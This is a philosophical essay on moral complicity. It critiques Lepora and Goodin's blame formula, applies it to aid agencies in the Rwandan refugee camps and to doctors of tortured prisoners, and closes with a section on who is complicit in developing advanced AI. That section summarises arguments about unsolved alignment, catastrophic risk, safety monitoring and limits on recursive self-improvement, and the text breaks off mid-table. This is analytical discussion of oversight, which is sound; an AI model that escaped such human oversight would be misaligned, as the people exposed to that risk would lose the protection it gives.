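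Bazargan-Forward's own account, on which people can be liable for what someone does at their behest, relies on agreements instead of matching purposes. He imagines a disabled man who asks a friend to clean his front yard. She later drives past an untidy yard and cleans it because she dislikes the sight of it, not realising that it is his, and recklessly damages the neighbours' orchids. Bazargan-Forward thinks the man is liable to make good the damage, even though his request did not cause her to act, because she had agreed to act for him. Such a relationship is stronger when the agreement is more formal, when more is at stake, and when both people see her as acting on his behalf. A stronger relationship makes him more liable for a given harm and liable for a wider range of harms. Collins and de Haan, by contrast, hold that shared intention directly affects only the range of harms.

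This kind of liability falls on the person who makes a request, for what someone else does to carry it out. The wife may be liable for what the doctor does at her request, but agreeing to help her does not make him liable for what she does. Similarly, a government that hires a nuclear technician may be liable for his work, but this is no reason to hold him liable for its bomb. Bazargan-Forward would hold such helpers liable for what they culpably cause, so on his account the liability of people who contribute only for pay again depends on how much they contributed and what they knew.

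## How the factors are combined into a judgement of blame

Lepora and Goodin bring their separate assessments together in one formula for pro tanto blame. In the sixth chapter of *On Complicity and Compromise*, they make blame a function of four things: how bad the principal wrongdoing is, how responsible the contributor is for her act, how much the act contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purposes. The online summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes the function out in full:

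blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The first term is blame for contributing to the wrong, and the second adds blame for sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and a clerk who is fully responsible for what she does makes a contribution of 0.2 to a wrong with a badness of 0.5. Her blame is 0.1 if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose at all, and 0.6 if she scores 0.5 for shared purpose.

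Responsibility multiplies both terms, so blame is zero if the contributor fails any one of its three conditions, such as acting voluntarily. A teller who opens a vault at gunpoint therefore bears no blame for complicity, even if he had always hoped someone would rob the bank. If badness is zero, there is no wrong to be complicit in. Zero contribution removes the first term, while zero shared purpose removes only the second, which is why the doctor who sells the wife her sleeping pills purely for money is still to blame.

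### Who did worse, and who is more to blame

Badness belongs to the wrong, not to the person who commits it. Lepora and Goodin illustrate this with a case in which Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim shoots the woman. Jim has done the worse thing, because killing someone is worse than inducing someone else to kill. But he acted under duress, which Lepora and Goodin think excuses him, while Sam is fully responsible. If the killing has a badness of 1 and Sam's contribution is 0.9, Sam's blame is at least 0.9. The formula for complicity doesn't apply to Jim, because he is the principal, but he isn't to blame for an act he isn't responsible for.

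Lepora and Goodin use the case to criticise how lawyers have tied an accomplice's guilt to that of the person who commits the crime. If Sam's blame depended on Jim's, excusing Jim would excuse Sam too. In their formula, each man's blame depends on the badness of the killing and on his own responsibility. Some people will doubt that a threat to his wife entirely excuses Jim for killing a stranger, but Sam would still be more to blame than Jim if it excused Jim only in part. If Jim were half responsible, his blame would be about 0.5, well below Sam's.

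A second example changes only the badness. In their chapter on the Rwandan camps in *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin imagine a scientist who builds an essential component for an atomic bomb and sells it to two governments. One tests its bomb in mid-ocean, and the other uses it on thousands of civilians in a neighbouring country. Lepora and Goodin judge the second sale worse, other things being equal. The scientist does the same work for both buyers, so the difference comes only from what the buyers do. If the bombing is a hundred times as bad as the test, the first term is a hundred times as large.

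This is hard to reconcile with Lepora and Goodin's rule that people should judge an act by what the agent could foresee. If the two governments looked equally peaceful when the scientist sold them the component, the two sales were equally blameworthy, whatever happened later. The example works only if the scientist had some reason to think that one of the buyers was more likely to use the bomb on people. It would be more consistent to define badness as the badness the contributor should have expected.

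### Averaging six scores

Contribution is the most complicated factor. Lawford-Smith reports that Lepora and Goodin suggest scoring it from 0 to 100 as a weighted average of centrality, proximity, irreversibility, temporality, planning role and responsiveness. A high score on one dimension therefore makes up for a low score on another, whereas the responsibility factor falls to zero if a single condition fails.

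Suppose a shopper buys a sweatshop T-shirt every month, and an engineer once sells a militia a part it could hardly have got elsewhere. If the factors are weighted equally, invented but plausible scores for the two cases produce an odd result.

| Dimension | One of the shopper's purchases | The engineer's sale |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 90 |
| Proximity | 10 | 50 |
| Irreversibility | 90 | 50 |
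| Temporality | 90 | 10 |
| Planning role | 0 | 0 |
| Responsiveness | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 33.5 | 33.3 |

The purchase makes almost no difference to the wrong, while the militia could hardly have managed without the sale. The purchase still ranks slightly higher in blame because the shopper can't undo it and repeats it every month.

A slightly higher weight for centrality is enough to reverse this result. If centrality counts for 20 per cent of the total and the other five dimensions share the rest equally, the shopper scores 32.2 and the engineer 35.6. But the same problem would arise with other scores. Centrality would need about 53 per cent of the total weight to guarantee that an act with a centrality of 1 never outranks an act with a centrality of 90, whatever their other scores. The same guarantee against an act with a centrality of 50 would require about 67 per cent, which would leave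 the other five dimensions with little influence on the total.

Some of these dimensions matter only in combination with others. If an act is very unlikely to affect the wrong, the fact that nobody can undo it is no reason to blame the agent more. Lepora and Goodin half acknowledge this in the Rwandan chapter, where they warn that "several of those factors may well interact". An average ignores such interactions, since a point of irreversibility adds the same amount whether centrality is 1 or 90.

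People who use the framework also disagree about what the scores measure. Lawford-Smith takes temporality to depend on whether an act is part of a repeated pattern, which is why a one-off sale scores only 10 in the table. Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, takes it to depend on whether the principal wrongdoing is still going on. On Luban's reading, the engineer might score 90 for temporality if the militia is in the middle of a campaign, which would raise the average from 33.3 to 46.7.

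### The case of sweatshop shoppers

Lawford-Smith's study of consumers is a fuller test because it applies all four factors to people who buy sweatshop goods. For badness, she recommends looking at the injustice done to the workers in a particular factory, not at global labour injustice as a whole. On responsibility, she thinks most shoppers buy voluntarily and know in general terms that workers are mistreated. She is less sure that they know they are contributing, because companies work hard to hide how they make things and many shoppers believe that one purchase never makes a difference. She suggests that buyers of chocolate and coffee may be complicit more often than buyers of electronics because the public knows more about those goods, even if the injustices behind electronics are worse.

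A single purchase can matter because of how shops reorder. Some order a new item each time one sells, and others wait until 100 or 1,000 have sold. Suppose a shop orders another 100 T-shirts whenever it has sold 100. A shopper who doesn't know how many have sold has about a 1 per cent chance of triggering an order for 100 more, so on average, buying one shirt causes the production of one shirt. The effect is small, perhaps a few minutes of a worker's day.

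Lawford-Smith doesn't put numbers on the six dimensions. She says a purchase is rarely if ever central, shoppers play no part in planning, and only the companies are responsive. But she says purchases are sometimes proximate, usually irreversible and very often repeated, and she concludes that consumers probably get a high score for contribution.

That conclusion doesn't follow from Lawford-Smith's own assessments unless irreversibility and repetition are given most of the weight. The shopper in the table fits her description fairly well and scores 33.5. Raising proximity from 10 to 50, to allow for the purchases that trigger an order, brings the average only to about 40. Giving weight to repetition also risks counting it twice, as with the monthly deliveries to a militia. She has already used it to show that shoppers are complicit at all, since someone whose purchases each have a 1 in 100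 chance of contributing can expect to contribute about once in 100 purchases.

Her advice to describe the injustice narrowly matters because a broader description can greatly increase the blame that the formula assigns for the same act. Suppose the wrong is the mistreatment of the workers who made one batch of shirts, with a badness of 1. If the shopper's contribution is 33.5 and responsibility is 1, the first term is also 33.5. Now suppose the wrong is described as the mistreatment behind a hundred such batches. Badness rises to 100, and centrality falls from 1 to 0.01 because the same purchase is a much smaller part of the larger wrong. The other five scores stay the same, so the shopper's contribution, which is the average of all six, only falls to about 33.3, and the first term rises to more than 3,300. The change of description alone has made the shopper about a hundred times as blameworthy.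 If the formula multiplied badness by centrality alone, the two changes would cancel out.

On shared purpose, Lawford-Smith expects shoppers' attitudes to range from disapproval to indifference, which reduces their blame without removing it. She finds the framework "not particularly easy to apply", since a user must first choose among several forms of involvement and then assess four factors, one with three parts and another with six. She also criticises it for not covering what complicit people owe afterwards, and takes suggestions from other philosophers, including Avia Pasternak, who argues that innocent beneficiaries of injustice should give up what they gained, and that people who knowingly seek out the benefit may owe the victims more than that.

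Slim is kinder in his review of *On Complicity and Compromise*. He finds the final framework "a bit clunky" but thinks it will help people and organisations think through their predicament. He considers the chapters that set up the thinking behind it the strongest in the book. Others have used the framework in ways that support his view. Neither Lawford-Smith nor Luban calculates a score, and Stanbury and colleagues turn the factors into questions to ask about doctors who work for fertility clinics.

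### Blame for wanting the wrong

The second term of the formula creates a different problem. The sympathiser who sits at home hoping that an assassin succeeds contributes nothing, so her first term is zero. But she fully shares the assassin's purpose, so the second term appears to make her blameworthy for complicity in the murder.

Lepora and Goodin's other rules prevent this, since only contributors can be complicit. The responsibility factor should exclude her too, because it measures responsibility for contributing, and she hasn't contributed.

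These rules only move the problem, however. Suppose that the sympathiser puts a coin in a collection for the assassin's fee. On scales from 0 to 1, she scores 1 for responsibility, 0.001 for contribution and 0.8 for shared purpose, and the murder scores 1 for badness. Her blame jumps from 0 to 0.801, nearly all of it for her attitude. If she had given the coin to a shoplifter whose theft scored 0.01 for badness, with the other scores unchanged, her blame would have been 0.80001. The formula therefore gives almost the same blame for wanting a murder as for wanting a theft.

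Lepora and Goodin's scale for shared purpose also has this problem, because it measures overlap, strength and guidance but not how bad the purpose is. A thief's friend can share the purpose of stealing a coat as completely as an assassin's friend shares the purpose of killing.

Adding the two terms also makes the result depend on the choice of units. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* measures contribution from 0 to 1, while Lawford-Smith reports a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a technician and a clerk help with the same wrong, which has the highest possible badness, and both are fully responsible. The technician contributes 0.6 and doesn't share the purpose. The clerk contributes 0.1 and scores 0.8 for shared purpose. On these scales, the technician's blame is 0.6 and the clerk's is 0.9. If badness, contribution and shared purpose all run from 0 to 100 instead, the technician's blame is 6,000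 and the clerk's is 1,080, so the change of scale reverses which of them is more to blame for the same acts.

A better formula would let shared purpose increase the blame for a contribution in proportion to its size:

blame = responsibility × badness × contribution × (1 + shared purpose)

If shared purpose runs from 0 to 1, a contributor who fully shares the wrongdoer's purpose bears twice the blame of one who doesn't share it at all. The sympathiser's blame for her coin falls to 0.0018, or a hundredth of that if the coin goes to the shoplifter. Changing the units of badness or contribution now changes everyone's blame by the same proportion, so it can't affect the ranking. Someone might want shared purpose to triple blame instead of doubling it, but that is an explicit moral choice. The drawback is that a person who longs for a murder but can contribute almost nothing bears almost no blame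 for complicity. Lepora and Goodin could accept this, since they already hold that acting on a wrongful purpose is blameworthy whether or not anyone shares it.

Slim mentions two cases from the book in which this choice could make a difference: a postman in Nazi Germany who delivered death sentences and plans for the Holocaust along with the ordinary mail, and Osama bin Laden's driver. Under the formula, the postman's blame is zero if he had no way of finding out what was in the envelopes, however terrible their contents. If he knew that some held death sentences, he is responsible for delivering them, but his contribution is probably small, because he had no part in the planning and another postman could have taken over the round.

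A driver knows who his passenger is, so ignorance is a less likely excuse, and the main uncertainty is about purpose. Two drivers might make exactly the same journeys, one for the wages and the other out of devotion to the cause. If each contributes 0.05 to wrongs with a badness of 1, the paid driver's blame is 0.05 under either formula. The devoted driver's is 1.05 under the original formula, twenty-one times as much, and 0.1 under the revised one. Most people would probably want the gap to be wider than two to one, but twenty-one to one seems too much for people who did the same thing.

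### Other ways to combine the scores

The average of the six dimensions of contribution needs a separate fix, because it lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. The simplest fix is to multiply the scores instead, but multiplying all six would give a contribution of zero to anyone who scores zero for planning. This would clear every contributor who merely follows a plan, including the engineer who supplied the militia.

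Multiplying centrality by the average of the other five scores is more promising. Another option is to require a minimum centrality score before the other scores count. A third is to drop totals and rank one person above another only when none of the first person's scores is lower and at least one is higher. The table shows the result of each rule for the shopper's purchase and the engineer's sale.

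| Rule | Shopper | Engineer | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 33.5 | 33.3 | Shopper, narrowly |
| Average with half the weight on centrality | 20.5 | 56 | Engineer |
| Product of all six scores | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Centrality (as a percentage) of the average of the other five | 0.4 | 19.8 | Engineer |
| Equal weights, with a minimum centrality of 5 | 0 | 33.3 | Engineer |
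| Higher only if no score is lower | none | none | No ranking |

Multiplying by centrality gives a sensible answer here and fits Lepora and Goodin's remark that the factors interact. Requiring a minimum centrality of 5 does too, but more crudely, since an act that scored 4.9 would not count at all and one that scored 5.1 would count in full. Both rules also give centrality more influence, which worsens its main fault, that it excuses people because someone else would have done the same. For example, a minimum of 5 would clear an arms dealer with five unscrupulous rivals, whose centrality is about 3.

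Luban's article describes a real case of this kind, comparing two lawyers who stayed in their government posts under the Nazis. Bernhard Lösener, the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on the persecution of the Jews, helped to draft the Nuremberg Laws of 1935. He later said he had stayed to limit the damage, and he did fight for clauses that reduced the number of people the laws covered. Helmuth James von Moltke worked for the Abwehr, the military intelligence service, where he tried to make the army obey international law. He never joined the Nazi Party, and he was executed for his part in the resistance.

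Luban points out that the persecution would have gone ahead without Lösener and would have covered more people, so his centrality is close to zero. Multiplying by centrality would all but clear him, and requiring a minimum level of it would clear him completely. Luban thinks this is a mistake. We may or may not excuse someone who says that another person would have done the same or worse, but Luban says "it would be insane to deny causation". In Luban's view, Lösener contributed to the evil by drafting the laws and reduced it by narrowing them, and the second fact doesn't cancel the first. His good effect on the outcome would count in Lepora and Goodin's separate judgement of whether staying was right overall.

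The third rule works well for ranking the two lawyers. Luban treats the principal wrongdoing as terrible in both cases and both men as having acted knowingly and voluntarily. He finds that Moltke made no causal contribution to wrongdoing, whereas Lösener made a substantial one. Moltke shared none of the Nazis' purposes, while Lösener was a party member by conviction who wanted Jews to have a tolerable but second-class status. Lösener is therefore at least as bad on every factor and worse on two, so he bears more blame, and reaching that conclusion doesn't require weighting the factors or scoring them numerically. Luban also considers character, which Lepora and Goodin leave out of their formula, but this doesn't change the order, since he finds both men courageous and Moltke took far greater risks.

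Few comparisons are so clear. If two people's scores on six dimensions were unrelated and never tied, the chance that either person would score higher on all six would be 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3 per cent. With four factors it would be 12.5 per cent. Actual scores are often related, so the rule should rank more pairs than this in practice, but it will still leave many unranked. For example, it could not rank Lösener against a colleague who drafted one minor decree with great enthusiasm, because the colleague contributed less but shared more of the purpose.

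A compromise is to agree on a range of weights and rank two people only if the order is the same throughout that range. The engineer's sale ranks above the shopper's purchase whenever centrality gets at least half the total weight, however the rest is divided. People who disagree about the exact weights could still accept that ranking. Someone who shares Luban's view of Lösener may refuse to give centrality that much weight, and would then have to leave the pair unranked or find another reason to think the engineer did worse.

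## The framework applied to aid agencies and to doctors of tortured prisoners

Lepora and Goodin end *On Complicity and Compromise* with aid agencies in the Rwandan refugee camps and doctors who treat tortured prisoners. Both help a wrongdoer because refusing would mean abandoning the victims. Many of these aid workers and doctors hate what they are contributing to. The difficult questions are how much they contribute and whether the good they do justifies that contribution.

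### The camps around Goma

The 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed between 500,000 and one million people in 100 days, most of them from the Tutsi minority. That July a Tutsi-led rebel movement, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, took power, and the defeated Rwandan army fled with its militias and a huge number of Hutu civilians. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995*, Binet's (2003) history of how Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) responded, reports that some civilians left under threat, many obeyed official propaganda and others feared reprisals. Between 500,000 and 850,000 people crossed into Zaire near the town of Goma in five days, according to *The Evolution of Mortality Among Rwandan Refugees in Zaire*, by Legros, Paquet and Nabeth.

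Lepora and Goodin's figure of more than 80,000 cholera deaths in ten days is far too high. Doctors diagnosed the first case on 20 July. *Public health impact of Rwandan refugee crisis* (Goma Epidemiology Group, 1995) estimated that 58,000 to 80,000 people fell ill with cholera within a month of the influx and that about 23,800 died. *Why treatment centres failed to prevent cholera deaths among Rwandan refugees* (1995), in the same issue of the Lancet, put cholera deaths at only 12,000. Dysentery killed many others, yet trucks collected only 48,347 bodies between 14 July and 14 August.

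When the epidemic subsided, aid workers found that the army and militia leaders controlled the camps. The leaders diverted aid, threatened refugees who wanted to go home and used the camps as bases for reconquering Rwanda. In November 1994 the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that a suspected militia leader was in charge of food distribution at Katale camp, and that UN officials thought 30 to 50 per cent of the refugees were not getting enough food or other help.

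Lepora and Goodin take the principal wrongdoing to be the use of refugees as human shields, which is a war crime. On this description, the aid agencies were not complicit in the genocide, which was over before most of them arrived in Goma. But Binet reports that the camp leaders openly intended to continue the war and complete the genocide. If the principal wrongdoing includes that plan, it is much worse, and its potential victims include Tutsi inside Rwanda as well as the refugees.

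### Sorting the people involved

Chapter 7 of *On Complicity and Compromise* assigns most of those involved to one of the ten forms of involvement.

| Who | What they did | Form | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army and militia leaders | Devised the plan to use the refugees and the aid, and carried it out | Co-operation | Co-principals |
| Radio journalists | Approved of the plan and broadcast propaganda that helped it work | Co-operation | Co-principals |
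| The self-proclaimed government in exile | Took part, at least implicitly, in making and executing the plan, and profited from it | Collusion | Co-principals |
| The government of Zaire | Let the army in with heavy weapons and made it easier to obtain more | Collaboration | Contributor |
| UN agencies and aid organisations | Supplied food, shelter, medical care and recognition | Complicity simpliciter | Contributors |

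The journalists' place in the table is debatable. If using people as shields includes persuading them to stay, the journalists' broadcasts are part of the wrong. If it means only sheltering behind them, the broadcasts are a cause of the wrong but not part of it.

One nurse's description of her work, "I close my eyes and I treat people", fits connivance well, but Lepora and Goodin hold that the agencies did more than overlook the abuse. The organisations knew, or should have known, that the leaders would divert part of the aid and use it to strengthen their control over the refugees. They supplied it anyway, mostly without expressing disapproval. Lepora and Goodin also reject "collaboration", because they find it hard to imagine an aid agency willingly complying with a plan to abuse civilians. Rejecting that label seems harder to justify for an agency that let the leaders decide who would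 receive food, but the choice of label makes little difference, since collaborators are contributors too.

### Setting up the camps and supplying them

Lepora and Goodin judge that setting up camps that mixed fighters with civilians was definitely essential to the wrong. If the agencies had kept the militias out, as international law requires, the army could not have used positions of authority in the camps to divert aid or hidden behind the people living there.

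The decision was also hard to reverse. Once the fighters had settled among the refugees, separating them was practically impossible, and agencies that needed local organisers gave the leaders still more power. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, automatically gave refugee status to everyone who entered, including people whose crimes should have disqualified them. Lepora and Goodin say that it could not later withdraw that status. When security worsened, UNHCR hired 300 people with powers of arrest but let a camp leader choose them. It also asked for lists of people entitled to food, which the militia leaders drew up.

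Food and water were at most potentially essential to the militias' aims. For Lepora and Goodin, aid was potentially essential only if the militias diverted it for use in war and if, in at least one possible course of events, they could not have achieved their aims without it. Rice that a family ate met neither condition.

The distinction is useful because it directs most of the criticism at how the agencies organised the camps rather than at their decision to help. However, an agency that contributed a lot isn't necessarily much to blame. Agencies that had five days to receive more than half a million people may have had no realistic way of disarming an army. In November 1994 the aid organisations in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the refugees from the perpetrators, and the Council did not provide one. Governments that could have sent a force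 bear much of the responsibility for the two groups remaining together after that.

### What was right on balance

Lepora and Goodin conclude that the agencies contributed knowingly and bore some moral responsibility, but that providing medical and logistical help at the height of the epidemic was right. The cholera figures support the conclusion that the help was right. The Goma Epidemiology Group assumed that 25 to 50 per cent of people with untreated cholera would die. The death rate among patients treated in clinics for diarrhoeal disease fell from 22 per cent on 23 July to 4 per cent on 26 July. If about 4 per cent of treated cholera patients died, treatment saved between 210 and 460 lives per 1,000 patients.

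The actual benefit may have been smaller. *Why treatment centres failed to prevent cholera deaths among Rwandan refugees* found that, despite the centres, far more people died than its authors expected. But Lepora and Goodin judge acts by what people could foresee, and anyone opening a clinic in July 1994 could reasonably expect to save many lives.

They do not extend this approval to everything the agencies did later. They say an agency should refuse when the harm of its complicity would outweigh the good of its help, and that deciding whether it does takes careful evaluation. The death rate at Katale fell from an average of about 41 per 10,000 people per day in the first three weeks to 3 by the end of August. Each further month of medical work probably saved fewer lives, while the leaders kept their hold on the camps.

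MSF's national sections disagreed about what to do. The French section withdrew from Zaire in November 1994 and from Tanzania in December, because it refused to legitimise the perpetrators or strengthen them with supplies. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed, arguing that the refugees still needed help and that some ways of ending the leaders' control had not been tried. The Belgians tried to reduce the leaders' control over aid, a strategy they called "humanitarian resistance", and the Dutch documented abuses in order to lobby governments. Seeing no improvement, both sections decided in July 1995 to close their programmes, and did so at the end of the year.

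Lepora and Goodin's framework is compatible with either choice in November 1994. *The Protection of Civilians and ethics of humanitarian governance* suggests that such arguments are so hard to settle because people who disagree about complicity often also disagree about what the alternatives are and what would happen if nobody acted. The French and Belgian sections could have agreed on every factor in the formula and still disagreed about whether the Belgian strategy would work.

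Legros and colleagues report that conditions in the camps did not change after some agencies withdrew. This suggests that each agency had low centrality, since others remained to supply the camps, though the agencies may still have mattered together. The presence of other agencies also weakens the case for staying, because if another agency would have treated a patient, the one that did treat him made less difference to his survival.

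### Special duties and necessity

A contributor's role also affects how much blame it deserves. Lepora and Goodin illustrate this with a swimmer drowning off a crowded beach. Every competent swimmer who fails to help may be to blame, but the lifeguard on duty is more to blame because rescuing people is her job. By the same reasoning, UNHCR was more to blame than a small charity for failing to screen the people it recognised as refugees, because deciding who counts as a refugee was part of its role.

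The formula for blame has no obvious place for special duties. If the responsibility factor runs from 0 to 1, a small charity that acted knowingly and voluntarily scores 1, and UNHCR cannot score higher. Lepora and Goodin could multiply the result by another factor, such as 1.5 for someone with a relevant special duty, but they would need to explain how to choose that factor.

Necessity, by contrast, excuses contributors who had no alternative or were coerced, like the teller at gunpoint. Lepora and Goodin are reluctant to blame refugees for remaining in the camps as part of the shield if the militias would almost certainly have killed them for rebelling, but they would blame refugees who could have walked away without sacrifice or risk.

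The agencies can't rely on this excuse, because they were free to leave, as the French section did. An agency that says it could reach the refugees only through the camp leaders is offering a different defence, that its help was justified. If it was, the agency did the right thing but still carries some *pro tanto* blame, whereas a refugee who stayed to avoid being murdered carries none.

### The prisoner who will be tortured again

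In the second case, interrogators have beaten a prisoner so badly that he may die. A doctor could greatly improve his chances, but she expects the interrogators to torture him again if he recovers. Lepora and Millum argue that she must find out what he wants before deciding whether to treat him, because only he can decide whether surviving is worth more torture. People usually know their own interests, their values partly determine those interests, and they have a right to decide what happens to their bodies. If he is unconscious, she should do what is medically best for him and ask him once he wakes.

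A doctor's special duties conflict, so they don't settle the matter here. Codes of medical ethics require her to act in her patient's interests, to respect his choices and to have nothing to do with torture. Refusing to treat him would satisfy the last requirement but might violate the other two. Necessity can excuse her only if the threat is serious enough. Lepora and Millum think that a credible threat to her life or her family's might excuse her, but that doctors should accept moderate risks for their patients and that the prospect of promotion is no justification.

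A doctor who decides to help can still limit what she contributes to the torture. Suppose the torturers want a certificate of the prisoner's fitness, and the prisoner has a heart condition that could kill him during torture. If he wants to stay alive, the doctor should report the condition but leave out anything else the torturers could exploit. Lepora and Millum compare two psychologists who know that interrogators will read their notes. One records that the prisoner is terrified of spiders, which gives the interrogators a method. The other writes only that he has an anxiety disorder, which is also accurate but doesn't tell them how to frighten him.

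Lepora and Millum also say that a doctor who treats the prisoner only because he asks her to is "minimally complicit", while one who does it because it is her job shares more of the torturers' intentions. This is difficult to reconcile with Lepora and Goodin's later formula. Suppose both doctors are fully responsible, neither wants the torture to happen, and both give the same treatment, which contributes 0.4 to further torture with a badness of 1. If both score 0 for shared purpose, each has a blame of 0.4. Lepora and Goodin could give the second doctor a small score for shared purpose because she intends to carry out the torturers' orders, but the first doctor's blame would still be 0.4. Her respect for the prisoner's wishes helps to show that she acted rightly, but it doesn't reduce her contribution to the torture.

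### Shue's objection

Shue doubts that this reasoning applies to the psychological torture that the CIA developed, and *Complicity and torture* gives three reasons. The methods aim to make a prisoner regress until he is completely compliant, so a doctor can't assume that the preferences the prisoner expresses are his own. The authorities also keep him disoriented and would not let him form a stable relationship with any one doctor, which makes it harder to find out what he wants. Even a doctor who knew what was good for the prisoner would not be free to act on it. In a passage that BioEdge's *The nuts and bolts of CIA torture* quotes, Shue finds it hard to imagine that a site like Guantanamo would ever let a doctor serve a prisoner's interests against the demands of its regime.

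In their reply, also called *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin accept that such torture may destroy a prisoner's capacity to decide. They argue that rejecting his request for treatment for that reason would victimise him further, because it would leave him without support. It could also reinforce the torturers' message that he is as helpless as a child, in which case refusing would itself be a form of complicity. The usual substitutes for consent are little help, because the doctor can't ask his family or be sure whether treatment that leads to more torture is in his interests.

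This is a good answer to the first point. A request from a damaged person is still better evidence of what he wants than no request, and refusing it does not restore his judgement. There is also some evidence against the second point. Lepora and Millum cite a Guantanamo detainee whom a doctor reportedly examined more than 25 times and talked with on more than half of those occasions.

The third point is harder to answer. Lepora and Millum's defence of the doctor assumes that she would follow the prisoner's wishes over the torturers' orders. If the regime never allows this, she can help him only when his wishes suit his torturers. She might still relieve his pain, but her presence also helps the torturers continue. The defence is therefore more convincing for an ordinary prison where a doctor can sometimes speak to a patient alone than for the system Shue describes.

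Doctors have faced this choice in practice. The Hastings Center's *Bioethics and Torture* mentions a humanitarian group that stopped treating detainees in Misrata, Libya, after finding that some were brought for care only to make them fit for more interrogation.

### Entering in order to reduce harm

Concern about complicity can lead people to act badly. Buth and colleagues (2018) warn aid agencies against "moral narcissism", caring more about one's image as a good person than about the people one could help. In 2014, for example, the government of Myanmar told MSF to leave Rakhine state, where MSF had treated people wounded in violence against the Rohingya minority. Elsewhere in the country, MSF was treating as many as 35,000 people for HIV. If MSF had denounced the government merely to avoid feeling complicit, those patients might have lost their treatment.

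Walker and London (2018), in *Weight(s) of complicity*, reply that ignoring complicity can produce its own kind of narcissism. They identify three risks for an agency that works alongside wrongdoers: it may harm others by contributing to the wrong, compromise its integrity and its staff's, and lose the public's trust. They doubt that there is one best way to balance these risks, and suggest that agencies with different priorities might do more good than agencies that all follow a single policy. The split within MSF was somewhat like this, since one section protested publicly while others went on treating patients. But the protest did the refugees less harm because other agencies stayed, so those who leave can't claim that everyone should have done the same.

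The charge of narcissism also doesn't fit the French section's stated reasons for leaving. Those reasons were about the power that aid gave to the perpetrators, and an agency can leave for such reasons out of concern for other people.

A similar dispute concerns services for people who use illegal drugs. *An ethical defense of safer supply* discusses Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino's argument that needle exchanges and supervised injection sites need not be complicit in wrongdoing, even if drug use is immoral. The argument depends on the premise that acts are wrong because of the harm they cause, since clean needles reduce that harm. Lepora and Goodin can defend such services without denying complicity, by saying that the contribution was right overall.

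The argument from reduced harm is easiest to accept when the person at risk is also the one who benefits. Someone can choose to use a needle exchange, and the tortured prisoner can ask for treatment. In Goma, aid benefited the refugees, but it also strengthened an army that threatened people in Rwanda who gained nothing from the aid and had no say in it. Saving refugees' lives could outweigh that danger during the epidemic, but the refugees' wish for the agencies to stay could not count as consent from the people in Rwanda.

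What the helper does also matters. Lepora and Millum think that if a state is going to amputate a prisoner's limb as punishment, he is better off with a surgeon and an anaesthetic than with an untrained official. They discuss this as a case of complicity, but under Lepora and Goodin's test the surgeon is a co-principal, because she performs the amputation, which is itself the wrong. Good motives and a better outcome for the victim may justify what she does, but they don't make her a mere contributor. An agency that treats people in a camp can more easily argue that it is only a contributor, since its medical work is not itself an abuse of the refugees.

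Anyone who joins a wrongdoer's organisation to make it less harmful, as some safety staff at AI developers hope to do, also needs enough freedom to change what happens there. In late 1994, the Belgian section had some reason to think it could weaken the camp leaders. After months without improvement, it had much less reason, and the same work became harder to justify.

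## What researchers, engineers and investors contribute to AI development

Few people doubt that the militia leaders around Goma did wrong, so the argument there was mostly about those who helped them. With AI developers, people disagree about whether the work being helped is wrong. Someone who denies that developing advanced AI is a principal wrongdoing can reject any ranking of researchers, engineers and investors by complicity without finding fault with Lepora and Goodin's framework.

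The wrong is most plausibly that of exposing people to a risk of catastrophe without their consent. This would wrong them even if no catastrophe followed, just as a man who fires a gun into a crowd wrongs the people in it even if he hits nobody.

### The critics' case and the developers' reply

Critics argue that the leading companies are trying to build machines more capable than any human, and that nobody yet knows how to make such machines reliably do what people want, a problem known as alignment. They warn that failure could cause human extinction, and that almost none of the people at risk have agreed to that risk, nor can they opt out. On this view, research that makes models more capable brings the danger closer while alignment remains unsolved, and taking a job that supports that research is a grave mistake, however good one's motives.

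Developers accept part of this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as the reason to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build even better ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

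Both companies reply that developers can manage the risk, and neither concludes that the work is wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that agreeing to such limits "would be very wise and help ensure safety and control". Anthropic has argued that its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as those safeguards held.

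This reply succeeds if the safeguards work well enough. People impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive, and nobody thinks they need each stranger's permission, so the disagreement is largely about the size of the risk. Defenders also appeal to the benefits of AI, but that is a weaker answer to a complaint about consent, since a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would probably help.

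Some people who do capabilities work offer another defence, that a careful company in the lead makes the whole field safer. If that is true of one developer, its work lowers the total risk, and it may be doing no wrong even if its rivals are. The premise could hold for one employer and fail for another, and some of these people think the same work would be bad at a rival company. But several companies can each believe they are the careful one, and they can't all be right.

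### Training, release or racing

Even if the critics are right about at least some developers, "exposing people to a risk" could refer to several acts. A model might be dangerous as soon as it exists, or only when the public can use it, or mainly because companies take less care when they are competing to build it. OpenAI has called for documentation before training continues, which implies that release is not the only dangerous step. Who counts as a co-principal depends on which act exposes people to the risk, because different people are involved in training, release and racing.

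| If the wrong is | Likely co-principals | Likely contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Training a dangerous model | Executives who approve the training run, and the researchers and engineers who carry it out | Investors, chip makers, engineers who only serve the finished model |
| Releasing it | Executives who approve the release, and the engineers who put the model into service | Researchers who trained it, investors, chip makers |
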